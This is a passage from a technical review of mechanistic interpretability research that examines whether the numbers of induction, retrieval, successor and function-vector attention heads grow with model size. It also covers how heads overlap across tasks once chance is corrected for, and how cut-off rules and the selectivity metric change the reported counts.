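Even where the number of heads is small, which heads they are can change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, screened the three 1-billion-parameter models at about ten points in training. Of all the heads that counted as induction heads when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only about a third counted at both points. Some early induction heads turned into attention sinks, and removing them no longer mattered. Others came to attend to the earlier copy of the current token, which is a step in induction, and removing those still hurt performance. The selectivity test no longer counted this second group, so it underestimates how many heads induction uses.

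The core's membership can settle later in training. After its main training, the 124M model continued training for a while on a second collection of web text, and Xu found the same five heads above the cut-off before and after.

### Retrieval heads

The induction results stop at models with 1 billion active parameters. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu and colleagues tested models with up to 34 billion parameters from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5). They computed each head's retrieval score over about 600 trials, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1, meaning that it copied at least a tenth of the needle.

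By this test, 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads in every model, and the share stayed near 5% despite large differences in model size. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything from the needle, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5.

The share of heads in this result is small, but a constant share means more heads in a larger model. On the question of numbers, the result is therefore evidence for dedicated heads, though people often cite it as evidence of a small, universal core. Yi-6B has 1,024 heads and Yi-34B has 3,360. At 5% in both, the count would rise from about 51 to 168, and even if Yi-6B were at the top of the range and Yi-34B at the bottom, it would rise from about 61 to about 101. The strictest cut-off leaves more room for a stable core, because 0.1% to 0.8% is 1 to 8 heads in the smaller model and 3 to 27 in the larger one, and those ranges overlap.

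Factors other than size also affect these numbers. Llama-2-7B and Yi-6B have the same total number of heads, but in their long-context versions, 12 heads in Llama and 36 in Yi copied something from the needle in every context tested. Tokui and colleagues found that the number of retrieval heads barely changed when they built models with fewer, wider heads, which is some evidence that the number of retrieval heads stays constant, rather than their share of all heads.

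The masking experiment confirms that retrieval heads matter, but it also suggests that the core isn't tiny. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, masking the 20 highest-scoring heads lowered the needle-test score to 63.6, compared with 94.7 after masking 20 random heads. Wu and colleagues had to mask more than 50 heads, about 5% of the total, before performance dropped below half. With some of the heads masked, the model often recalled only part of the needle, such as going to Dolores Park but not eating a sandwich there. Retrieval seems to depend on dozens of heads, whereas induction seems to depend on three or four.

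Wu and colleagues also compared each head's score in a base model with its score in a model derived from it. The correlation was 0.84 for Llama-2-7B and its long-context version, 0.87 for Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 for Mistral-7B and Mixtral, which has many more parameters. Between families it was close to zero. Since derived models inherit their heads, even the high correlation between Mistral-7B and Mixtral is poor evidence for a stable core. The near-zero correlations don't count against a stable core either, because there is no reason to expect the tenth head of layer 12 in one family to match the same head in another.

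Later work confirms that retrieval heads recur, but adds little about how their number changes with size. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, looked for them in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a simpler test that measures how often a head attends most strongly to the needle just before the model answers.

| Model | Total heads | Retrieval heads | Share |
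|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 47 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 59 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 87 | 8.5% |

Masking the 87 heads reduced recall from perfect to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. The count still differs twofold between models of about the same size, so we would learn almost nothing from comparing one small and one large model from different families. The heads selected also depend on the test. When Bayram scored heads by their attention while the model was writing out the answer, the new list overlapped with the old one by only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B.

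Studies of larger models don't provide the missing count. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that a relatively small subset of heads, mostly in the later layers, retrieves strongly in two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two versions have similar patterns, which they may have inherited. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds a related kind of head in models of 32 and 42 billion parameters, but it selects the top 50 heads in each, so the number is the same by design.

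### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) had earlier reported that one kind of head recurs across model sizes. In *Successor Heads*, they found heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" or "7" into "8". They report such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, a much wider range than Xu's.

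Their test uses the model's weights directly. For a token $t$, such as "Monday", they compute

$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, \text{MLP}_0(W_E \, t).$$

Here $W_E$ turns the token into a vector, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first feed-forward block, $W_{OV}$ gives what the head writes when it attends only to that token, and $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every possible next token. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. A successor head is one that succeeds on more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, which include numbers, months, days and letters. This test measures what a head would write, while selectivity measures where it attends.

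Pythia 1.4B is the best example of a tiny core. One of its 384 heads has a successor score eight times as high as the next. Gould and colleagues took 64 passages in which the model had to continue a numbered or lettered list, and removed each head's direct contribution to the answer. The same head mattered most in all 64. They also found that this head relies on features that represent a number's last digit, so "2", "32" and "February" share one. Similar features appear in Pythia 2.8B and a medium-sized GPT-2, which suggests a shared mechanism.

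But not every model has a successor head, so counting upwards doesn't require this core. GPT-2 Large has none among its 720 heads, and Gould and colleagues say they picked it at random from the models without one, so there must be others. It can't just be too small, since smaller models have successor heads. Either it counts upwards another way, perhaps using several heads that each fail the test, or it counts less well.

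A later experiment gives the idea only weak support. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) had Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE continue 118 short sequences. In each model, Xu removed the five heads that best fit the expected pattern of attending to the current token, and compared the damage with that from removing five heads at random from the same layers, over ten draws.

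| Model | Accuracy lost, chosen heads | Accuracy lost, random heads (average ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 points | 21 ± 30 points |
| OLMo 1B | 81 points | 58 ± 18 points |
| OLMoE | 2 points | 21 ± 32 points |

In the first two models, removing the chosen heads hurt the task more than removing the average random set, but the difference was small relative to the variation among random sets. In OLMoE it hurt less than the random average, and removing the previous-token heads hurt most. This doesn't refute Gould and colleagues, because many heads attend to the current token without counting upwards, and Xu didn't use the successor score to choose which heads to remove. It means that the attention pattern is a poor way to find successor heads. Neither study counts the successor heads at each size. Gould and colleagues' comparison across models plots only the best head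 in each, so it can show that a model has at least one successor head but not whether larger models have more.

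## The case that the same heads take on more tasks

Larger models can do many things that smaller ones can't. If each function still depends on a small core of heads, one explanation is that the same heads contribute to more tasks. A head that copies a word from earlier in the prompt could help a model answer a question, continue a list or translate a sentence, as long as other components determine which word to copy.

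For this view to hold, the sets of strong heads for different tasks would have to overlap by more than chance, and the overlap would have to increase with model size. Researchers have good evidence of overlap but hardly any that it increases. In the most direct comparison across sizes, it stayed about the same.

### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose a model has $N$ heads, and two tasks each have $m$ strong heads. If the two sets were unrelated, each head in one set would have a probability of $m/N$ of also being in the other. The expected number of shared heads is therefore

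$$m \times \frac{m}{N} = \frac{m^2}{N}.$$

Two random sets of $m$ heads, drawn from a model with $N$ heads, share on average a fraction $m/N$ of their members. Sets that each contain 30% of the model's heads would therefore share about 30% of their members by chance, while sets of 2% would share about 2%. An overlap of 40% would be weak evidence of reuse for the larger sets but strong evidence for the smaller ones.

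One way to correct for this is to measure how far the observed overlap $o$ lies between the chance overlap $c$ and complete agreement:

$$\frac{o - c}{1 - c}$$

This gives 0 for chance and 1 for identical sets.

Correcting for chance can change whether overlap appears to grow with model size. Suppose two tasks each have 30 strong heads and share 9 of them, in both a 144-head model and a 1,024-head model. The raw overlap is 30% in both. But chance alone would produce about 6 shared heads in the smaller model and fewer than 1 in the larger, so the corrected overlap rises from 0.12 to 0.28.

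### Overlap in a 66-billion-parameter model

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) provides an early result from a model well above the usual 7 billion parameters. The researchers studied OPT-66B, an open Meta model with 4,608 heads, on 14 tasks such as science questions, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing each head separately to test it would have taken too much computation, so they used gradients to estimate how sensitive the model's loss is to each head's output. They then removed heads 10% at a time, starting with the least important for the task. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone.

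The remaining 30% is nearly 1,400 heads, which is not a small core, but the sets for different tasks overlap. The top 30% of heads for ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task, include 71% of the top 30% for COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect) and 76% of the top 30% for Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Corrected for the 30% overlap expected by chance, these values are 0.59 and 0.66.

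Even 30% may be too low a baseline, because the important heads cluster in the middle layers. If they were all placed at random within one half of the layers, two sets would share 60% of their members. The real clustering is looser, so a fair baseline is between 30% and 60%.

The overlaps also fit poorly with the correlation of 0.13 that Bansal and colleagues report for both pairs. If two rankings agreed this well about which heads belong in the top 30% and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation would be about 0.4. The overlaps and correlations could both be right if the rankings disagree within the top and bottom groups, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely much on the exact percentages. The rankings are also fairly unstable. For the same task, rankings from prompts with no worked examples and prompts with one have an average correlation of only 0.39.

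A more direct test is to prune the model for one task using another task's ranking of the heads. Bansal and colleagues found that accuracy on COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD hardly changed until half of the heads were gone, whichever of several rankings they used. But when they removed 70% of heads by ReCoRD's ranking, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande dropped sharply. They take this as a sign that the tasks share important heads, but it seems to be better evidence that they don't, since the heads that matter most for ReCoRD weren't enough for the other two tasks. The drop was smaller with one worked example in the prompt and faded away with five, so tasks may share more heads when the model has examples to follow.

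Bansal and colleagues also looked for induction heads, using repeated random tokens. Only a small set of heads both attended to the right place and copied the token they found there. Removing the 20% of heads that mattered least for the 14 tasks left most of the model's total induction attention intact, so induction heads tend to be among the important ones. Other heads matter too, and some tasks depend on induction heads more than others do.

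Heads that several tasks share may not do the difficult part of those tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem about its own two tasks, which both end in a yes-or-no answer. The heads they share might process that answer rather than weigh the evidence. Most of the OPT-66B tasks also have the model choose among given answers, which may explain some of the overlap.

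### One circuit for two tasks

Finding out whether individual heads do the same job in two tasks requires a closer look at them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. One circuit performs indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary. The other performs Colored Objects, in which a prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask what color the pencil is.

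Merullo and colleagues traced each circuit backwards with path patching. They began with the heads that affect the answer directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. Path patching sends signals from a corrupted prompt through chosen connections, as Tigges and colleagues' search does, but it measures the effect instead of estimating it.

In both circuits, some early heads detect that a name or an object has appeared twice, and mover heads at the end copy a word from the prompt into the answer. The circuits differ in how other heads influence what the mover heads copy. In indirect object identification, three inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three other heads collect information about the question and steer them toward the right color.

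When Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% of heads that mattered most at each stage, 25 of 32 heads (78%) were in the circuits for both indirect object identification and Colored Objects. The 32 appear to be all the heads in either circuit, with four only in the first and three only in the second. If so, the circuits have 29 and 28 heads, and two random sets of those sizes would share about 2. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify overlap exactly, but the overlap here is so far above chance that the choice of measure hardly matters. They also give a counterexample from GPT-2 Small, where the circuits for indirect object identification and the greater-than task share essentially no heads.

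Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the shared part works the same way in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium always answers Colored Objects with one of the three colors, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads respond to the colors but don't single out the wrong ones. They forced four heads to split their attention between the two wrong colors. Three were the inhibition heads, and the fourth was a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the three inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colors, as expected from the other task's circuit.

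This is good evidence that inhibition heads can control mover heads on either task. The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters had to know the wrong answers to direct the heads' attention to them. The experiment also shows only what the inhibition heads could do for Colored Objects. In the unmodified model they slightly hurt performance on that task, so they are an example of heads that could be reused but aren't.

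The study offers little evidence about size. Every part of the indirect object identification circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small was also active in GPT-2 Medium. But GPT-2 Small does so poorly on Colored Objects, the second task, that Merullo and colleagues couldn't use it to compare the overlap at two sizes. To explain why larger models do better, they speculate that deeper models may have additional inhibition heads in later layers, where the model has already identified which object the question is about. If so, growth would add heads to an existing role, as the dedicated-heads hypothesis predicts.

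### Heads that represent the task

Function-vector heads are natural candidates for reuse, because their output depends on the task the prompt demonstrates. Some of the best evidence comes from Yin and Steinhardt, who scored every head on 26 tasks, averaged the scores, and measured how removing the top heads affected accuracy on 19 other tasks. In all 12 models, accuracy fell substantially, and by more than when they removed induction heads. The same heads therefore contribute to tasks that weren't used to select them, although a few of the 19 are variations on the original 26.

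Larger models also seem to rely more on function-vector heads, which adapt to the task, and less on heads that simply continue patterns. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either type does similar damage to accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt. As models grow, removing function-vector heads does more and more damage compared with removing the other type.

We would expect this if models gained abilities by reusing heads, but it doesn't measure how many tasks each head takes on. The function-vector score is an average across tasks, so a head could get the same score by helping a little with every task or a lot with a few. The scores show no clear trend with model size. Yin and Steinhardt also remove a fixed percentage of heads, so they remove more heads from models that have more.

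They did compare the overlap with chance. In seven of the 12 models, no head is in the top 2% for both types. In the other five, the two sets overlap by 5% to 15%, while random sets would share about 2%. An overlap of zero means little because the sets are so small. Each has about three heads in Pythia 160M and about 20 in Pythia 6.9B, and even at 20, random sets would share fewer than 0.5 heads on average. The rankings are more informative. In most models, the top heads of one type score higher on the other type's test than roughly 90% to 95% of all heads, so the two abilities tend to go together.

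Training may explain why the same heads take on more tasks. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training and found that induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appear around step 16,000. Many heads that end up as strong function-vector heads have high induction scores early in training, which fall as their function-vector scores rise. They found no heads that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads.

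Whether this counts as reuse depends on what happens to the original function. The heads may give up induction for a mechanism that works better, or they may keep doing induction while adding other functions. In the second case, their induction scores may fall only because they now attend to more kinds of pattern. Yin and Steinhardt's evidence leans toward replacement. Removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores still does a lot of damage, which would be surprising if the combination of functions were what mattered. Some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so replacement doesn't explain everything. But if replacement is mostly right, these heads do different jobs at different times in training rather than several jobs in the finished model.

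### General-purpose heads in translation

Translation offers another way to look for reuse, because a model has to resolve many kinds of ambiguity in many languages. To translate "it" into German, for example, a model needs the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) forced one head at a time to place 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as that noun. They then measured whether the model got better at telling the right translation from a wrong one. Testing every head on every kind of word takes a lot of compute, so they used gradients to pick the most promising candidates.

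Their experiments covered four models, four target languages and four kinds of ambiguity. In every model, they found at least one "general-purpose" head, which helped with different languages and ambiguities when they directed it at different words.

The sharing has clear limits. In EuroLLM 1.7B, largely the same heads helped with missing verbs (English can say "I did" where other languages need the full verb) for every target language, but the heads that helped with gender overlapped much less. Maka and colleagues link this to their earlier finding that training a model on one kind of ambiguity doesn't improve how it handles the others. As with the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium, forcing a head's attention shows what it could contribute, which may be more than it normally does.

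Maka and colleagues studied EuroLLM at 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, but their results don't allow a proper comparison by size. They tested every head of the larger model on only five of the ten relations between words, chosen using results from the smaller model, and left out two of the four kinds of ambiguity. They name two general-purpose heads in the smaller model and one in the larger, but only as examples. In their main analysis, they count shared heads only for the smaller model and don't compare the count with chance.

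### Sharing across languages at different sizes

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* gives the clearest comparison of head sharing at different model sizes, though across languages rather than tasks. It repeats the needle test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans, and counts a head as a retrieval head if it copies at least 1% of the needle. This cut-off is much looser than the 10% Wu and colleagues used, so the sets of retrieval heads are larger.

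| Model | Total heads | Retrieval heads in at least one language | Retrieval heads in all five | Expected in all five by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 203 | 117 (57.6%) | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 183 | 84 (45.9%) | less than 0.1 |
| Phi-3.5 3B | 1,024 | 212 | 88 (41.5%) | less than 0.1 |

The study reports the raw overlaps. The chance figures in the last column extend the earlier formula to five sets, $N(m/N)^5$, where $m$ is the average number of retrieval heads per language (about 160 in Qwen2.5-7B). Sharing is hundreds of times more common than expected by chance. This is less surprising than it would be for five different tasks, because the task and the needle are the same each time, only translated.

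The smallest of the three models shares the fewest heads, but the study attributes the differences mainly to training data. Models trained on more non-English text share more retrieval heads across languages. The study repeated the test on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which are a better comparison because they belong to one family. The proportions of shared and language-specific heads stayed largely the same. This is evidence against reuse growing with size, at least for retrieval across languages and above 7 billion parameters. Reuse may still grow in smaller models, or across tasks that differ more.

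The fraction of heads common to all the tested languages also depends on how many languages there are. It was smaller when the study tested Qwen2.5-7B on seven. Any set of heads will look less general as more tasks are added, so a comparison between model sizes has to use the same tasks for each.

The study also shows that an overlap is easy to misjudge without a chance baseline. It identifies a second type of head, the retrieval-transition head, which attends to the original word in the needle while the model writes its translation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 50 heads of this type and the top 50 retrieval heads share 25 to 30 heads, depending on the language. The study calls this overlap limited, but chance would produce only about 3 shared heads.

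Retrieval-transition heads also matter for tasks that require no translation. Masking the top 25 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on math word problems posed and answered in the same language by 54 points on average, compared with 9 points for random heads. The heads may be reused across tasks, but the model may also need them just to write coherent sentences. Masking them would then hurt almost every task, even if they did nothing specific to it. When the study examined exam questions that Qwen2.5-7B newly got wrong after similar masking, 31% of the English answers and 64% of the German answers were incoherent.

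To test whether reuse grows, researchers would need to count the tasks each head contributes to at several model sizes, correct for the overlap expected by chance, and exclude heads that the model needs for any text. Yin and Steinhardt's method is a good starting point, because it scores every head on each task before averaging, and they have already applied it to seven Pythia models. Choosing the tasks would still be difficult, because a fair comparison should use tasks that every model can do, but the hypothesis is mainly about abilities that only larger models have.

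## How the cut-off for importance decides the count

Pythia 410M has 384 attention heads and Pythia 1B has 128. Whether Pythia 410M also has more induction heads depends on how one counts them, and Xu's measurements support at least four answers. The last two rows below come from the test in which a model continues 2,000 repeated patterns. Each gives the smallest set of heads Xu tried whose removal had the stated effect.

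| Rule | Pythia 1B | Pythia 410M | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction selectivity of at least 50 | 3 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Induction selectivity above a noise floor | 33 | 71 | 2.2 |
| Removal leaves at most two right answers | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Removal leaves no right answers | 11 | 11 | 1.0 |

Pythia 410M has three times as many heads in total. The number of induction heads grows slightly faster than the total under the first rule, which fits the dedicated-heads hypothesis, but doesn't grow at all under the last rule, which fits a stable core. The models and the test are the same under each rule, so the difference comes entirely from the cut-off.

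### Four rules for drawing the line

Most studies of strong heads use one of four cut-off rules. The table shows how the count under each rule would change if a model grew from 144 heads to 1,024.

| Rule | Example | 144 heads | 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | top 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fixed percentage | top 2% | 3 | 20 |
| Fixed score | retrieval score of at least 0.1 | however many pass | however many pass |
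| Noise floor | above 99% of scores for random positions | however many pass, about 1 by chance | however many pass, about 10 by chance |

Researchers who count a fixed number of top heads as important assume that the core stays constant, and those who count a fixed percentage assume that it grows in proportion to the total number of heads, so neither cut-off can test which is right. Both are still fine for other purposes, and they are interchangeable when two models have the same number of heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* ranks heads by how strongly they attend like induction heads and removes them in that order from models of equal depth. The removals harm the model built by duplicating layers more than the ordinary one. This is a fair comparison of how much the two models rely on their top heads, and it doesn't depend on how many induction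 heads either is judged to have.

Using a fixed number of heads as the cut-off can still give the wrong idea of whether a type of head matters. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* masks the top 15, 25 or 50 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measures average accuracy on math word problems across four languages.

| Heads masked | Points lost, retrieval heads | Points lost, random heads |
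|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 25 | 21.8 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 47.6 | 18.7 |

Someone who tried only 15 heads would conclude that retrieval heads matter less than random ones for this task, while someone who tried 50 would conclude the opposite. The number of heads chosen also affects how much reuse there seems to be. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 retrieval heads for English and the top 15 retrieval-transition heads share 2 heads (13%), while the top 100 of each share 63. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two sets of 100 would share only about 13 heads that way, so most of the increase is real.

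Yin and Steinhardt use a fixed percentage, following *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They count the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. Their models have between 48 and 1,200 heads, so this rule gives 1 head of each type in the smallest model and 24 in the largest, whatever the heads do.

The 2% rule also affects their main experiment, where they remove induction heads but spare the top 2% of function-vector heads, which means about 3 heads in Pythia 160M and 20 in Pythia 6.9B. If ten heads carried the function-vector mechanism at every size, the rule would protect all ten in the large model but only about three in the small one. Removing induction heads would then look less harmful in the large model for that reason alone. This could exaggerate the trend they report but can't fully explain it,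 because the gap between the two types of head also widened with size when they spared no heads.

A fixed cut-off score is a better rule for this question because it doesn't force the count to rise or stay flat, but the score is hard to choose. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, 3% to 6% of heads score above the cut-off of 0.1, and another 25% to 52% score between 0 and 0.1. A researcher who counted every head that ever copies from the needle would report 27% to 55% of heads.

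The 0.1 cut-off also doesn't correspond to a change in what the model can do. When Wu and colleagues masked heads starting with the highest-scoring, answers typically started to lose details once the heads scoring above 0.4 were gone. A cut-off of 0.4 would be as justified as 0.1, and it would give a much smaller core.

The multilingual study uses a much looser cut-off of 0.01, which it mistakenly attributes to Wu and colleagues. If a needle is 20 tokens long, a head can reach 0.01 by copying one token in every fifth trial. By this standard, 18% to 26% of the heads in the three models are retrieval heads in at least one language. The study also defines retrieval-transition heads with 0.01, but it uses 0.1 when it describes them as sparse. Much of the difference between "3% to 6%" in one paper and "26%" in the other comes from the cut-off, so a reader who compared them might wrongly conclude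 that newer models have far more retrieval heads.

### What happens when the cut-off moves

Xu chose an induction selectivity of 50 as the cut-off after experiments on Pythia 410M, where removing all heads above 50 reduced accuracy to zero. Xu then applied the same cut-off to the three models with about 1 billion active parameters, and later checked it by trying cut-offs of 100, 50, 30, 10 and 2. The table gives the most informative results. The numbers of right answers are calculated from the accuracies Xu reports.

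| Model | Cut-off | Heads removed | Right answers of 2,000, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 100 | 8 | 74 → 2 |
| Pythia 410M | 50 | 11 | 74 → 0 |
| Pythia 1B | 50 | 3 | 81 → 5 |
| Pythia 1B | 30 | 6 | 81 → 1 |
| Pythia 1B | 10 | 11 | 81 → 0 |
| OLMo 1B | 100 | 2 | 20 → 1 |
| OLMoE | 100 | 3 | 96 → about 1 |
| OLMoE | 30 or 50 | 4 | 96 → 0 |

OLMoE's count is the most stable. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 30 adds no heads, and raising it to 100 reduces the count from four to three, according to the caption of the accompanying plot, though Xu's text gives the same four heads for the whole range up to 100. In OLMo 1B, two heads account for nearly all the effect of removing heads, and removing more makes little or no difference. In Pythia 1B, by contrast, the count doubles when the cut-off drops from 50 to 30 and nearly doubles again at 10.

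Xu concludes that the three models do induction at different "granularities", with two sharp specialists in OLMo 1B, four heads in OLMoE, and six or more heads with several roles in Pythia 1B. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Removing two heads from OLMo 1B destroys 95% of its accuracy, and removing three from Pythia 1B destroys 94%, yet Xu treats only the first set as complete. With a cut-off of about 94% for both models, the count would be two heads in OLMo 1B and three in Pythia 1B.

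The models differ mostly in how many right answers they had left. OLMo 1B had one, so removing more heads could not have shown much of an effect. Pythia 1B had five, and removing the next three heads eliminated four of them. A change of four answers in 2,000 could easily be chance.

A plateau like OLMoE's is still the best sign that a count is meaningful, because readers then don't have to accept one particular cut-off. It would help if studies reported both the count and the range of cut-offs over which it holds.

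### What selectivity measures

The sweeps rely on a selectivity of 50 meaning the same thing in every model, which depends on how Xu calculated selectivity. The printed formula can't produce values above about 255 for these texts, but the highest reported value is 98 million, for a previous-token head in Pythia 1B.

Xu's companion paper on composed tasks calls the denominator a "uniform-other baseline". This could mean an even spread of attention, as in the printed formula, or the average attention the head actually gives to the other positions.

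Figures for the 51-million-parameter model that recalls code words confirm that it was the second. One head gives 0.228 of its attention to the code word and 0.011 to the current token, and another gives 0.268 and 0.022. Xu reports selectivities of 76 and 95 for them. The printed formula would give about 58 and 68. Dividing instead by each head's average attention to the roughly 253 remaining tokens gives the reported values, so the working formula must be close to

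$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a}{(1-a-c)/n},$$

where $a$ is the attention to the target, $c$ is the attention to the current token and $n$ is the number of other tokens.

With this denominator, selectivity has no upper limit. As a head nears perfect attention, the numerator barely changes while the denominator approaches zero. The table converts selectivity into attention for a 256-token text, ignoring the current token.

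| Selectivity | Attention on the target |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 50 | 16% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 681 | 73% |
| 27,776 | 99.1% |
| 98 million | 99.9997% |

The previous-token head with a selectivity of 98 million scores about 3,500 times as high as the one at 27,776, but it directs less than one percentage point more of its attention to the previous token. Scores this high may also partly reflect rounding. A selectivity of 98 million implies an average attention of about $10^{-8}$ on each other token, which is below the smallest positive number in the 16-bit format that Xu used for most measurements (about $6 \times 10^{-8}$). Xu switched to 32 bits for early versions of Pythia 1B because small attention values were disappearing. Rounding doesn't affect a count with a cut-off of 50 or 100, since these heads would pass anyway, but it is a good reason not to compare the top scores of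 different models.

However, the counts depend on the length of the text. A selectivity of 50 requires 16% of a head's attention in a text of 256 tokens but less than 5% in one of 1,024. Xu used 256 tokens throughout the induction test, so the models are comparable with one another, but the same cut-off would require a smaller share of attention in a study with longer texts.

### What attention sinks do to the ratio

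A larger worry is that Xu doesn't say whether the first token, the target of attention sinks, counts among the "other" positions in the denominator. The figures from the 51-million-parameter model can't settle this, because they come from first-layer heads, and Xu finds no attention sinks in that layer.

Consider a hypothetical head that gives 80% of its attention to the first token, 16% to the correct token and 4% to everything else. If the first token counts as one of the other tokens, the head's selectivity is 48, just below the cut-off of 50. If it doesn't count, the selectivity is about 1,000. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because the head gives most of its attention to the first token but four-fifths of the rest to the correct one.

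One such head, in Pythia 410M, has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. It gives either about a third or about 15% of its attention to the induction target, depending on how Xu treated the first token. Xu classifies it as an attention sink because that is its strongest pattern, but removing it alone halves the model's induction accuracy. A count of induction heads that gave each head a single label would leave it out.

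The share of heads that are sinks also varies between models, which could shift the counts. In Xu's study of how circuits develop, sinks make up 81% of heads in the finished OLMo 1B and 76% in OLMoE, but closer to half in Pythia 1B. The share in OLMoE rises during training, from 3.5% after 20 billion tokens to 76% at the end. Over the same period, the number of its heads above the induction cut-off falls from at least five to four. In Pythia 1B, that number falls from at least five after about 6 billion tokens to three at the end.

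Some of these heads do stop contributing to induction, as Xu's ablations show. But if the first token counts in the denominator, a head could also drop below 50 because its default attention to the first token increased. The simplest fix would be to report attention to the target directly, as Yin and Steinhardt do for induction. They give the model the same 50 random tokens twice and record the share of attention that each head puts on the correct token during the repetition, averaged over 1,000 such sequences. An attention sink on the first token would still lower this score, but the score is always between 0 and 1 and readers can see what it means.

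### What a noise floor counts

Xu sets the cut-off at a noise floor, using a statistical test instead of choosing a score. For each model, Xu recomputes the induction selectivity 500 times with a random position in place of the correct one, excluding special positions such as the first token. The noise floor is the 99th percentile of these random scores, the value that only 1% of them exceed. A head counts if its real induction selectivity is above this value.

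The cut-off is set so that about 1% of heads with no preference for the induction target will pass by chance. That would be 1.4 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M and 3.8 of the 384 in Pythia 410M. The actual counts are 26 and 71, so chance explains very little of them. OLMo 1B has the lowest count, 12, but chance would still produce only between 2 and 3.

But a head can differ reliably from noise and still do almost nothing. Xu notes that a selectivity of 2 is already above the floor in every model, and in a text of 256 tokens this is less than 1% of a head's attention. The ablations confirm that most of these heads are unimportant for the task. In OLMo 1B, 12 heads are above the floor, and two of them account for 95% of accuracy. In OLMoE, 70 heads are above the floor, and four account for all of the accuracy.

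The count also depends on how much data the test uses. Averaging over more sequences generally makes random scores less variable, which lowers the noise floor and lets weaker heads pass. With enough data, almost any consistent preference would count. So the noise floor can be used to count the heads with a detectable tendency toward induction, but not to determine how many heads matter.

The floor is therefore weak support for Xu's claim that a constant 17–19% of heads specialize. Xu suggests that attention sinks make the share above the floor vary among the larger models. But OLMo 1B and OLMoE have nearly the same proportion of sinks, so sinks can't explain the wide gap between their shares.

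These figures also contain an unexplained inconsistency. Xu proposes a selectivity of 2 as a first filter and says it keeps 21–38% of heads. But 2 is above the floor, so the filter should keep fewer heads than the floor does, and only 4.7% of heads in OLMo 1B are above the floor. The numbers can agree only if the filter also keeps heads that are selective for other patterns.

### Low accuracy and unstable controls

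Counting only the heads whose removal damages the model avoids the problems with attention scores, but the model must do the task well enough for damage to show. Five of Xu's natural-text models, all except the 124-million-parameter one, have accuracies between 1% and 5% on the induction test before any heads are removed. Pythia 1B starts at about 4%, so removing heads can lower its accuracy by at most four percentage points but could raise it by 96.

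Removing random heads shows how much this matters. In one draw, removing 11 random heads raised Pythia 1B's accuracy to 36%. Xu made eight more draws in each of the three 1-billion-parameter models, each time removing as many random heads from each layer as that layer has heads with an induction selectivity of at least 10.

| Model | Intact model | Average after removing random heads | Standard deviation | Range |
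|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 points | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 1.12% | 0.40 points | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 6.73% | 3.49 points | 3.85–15.60% |

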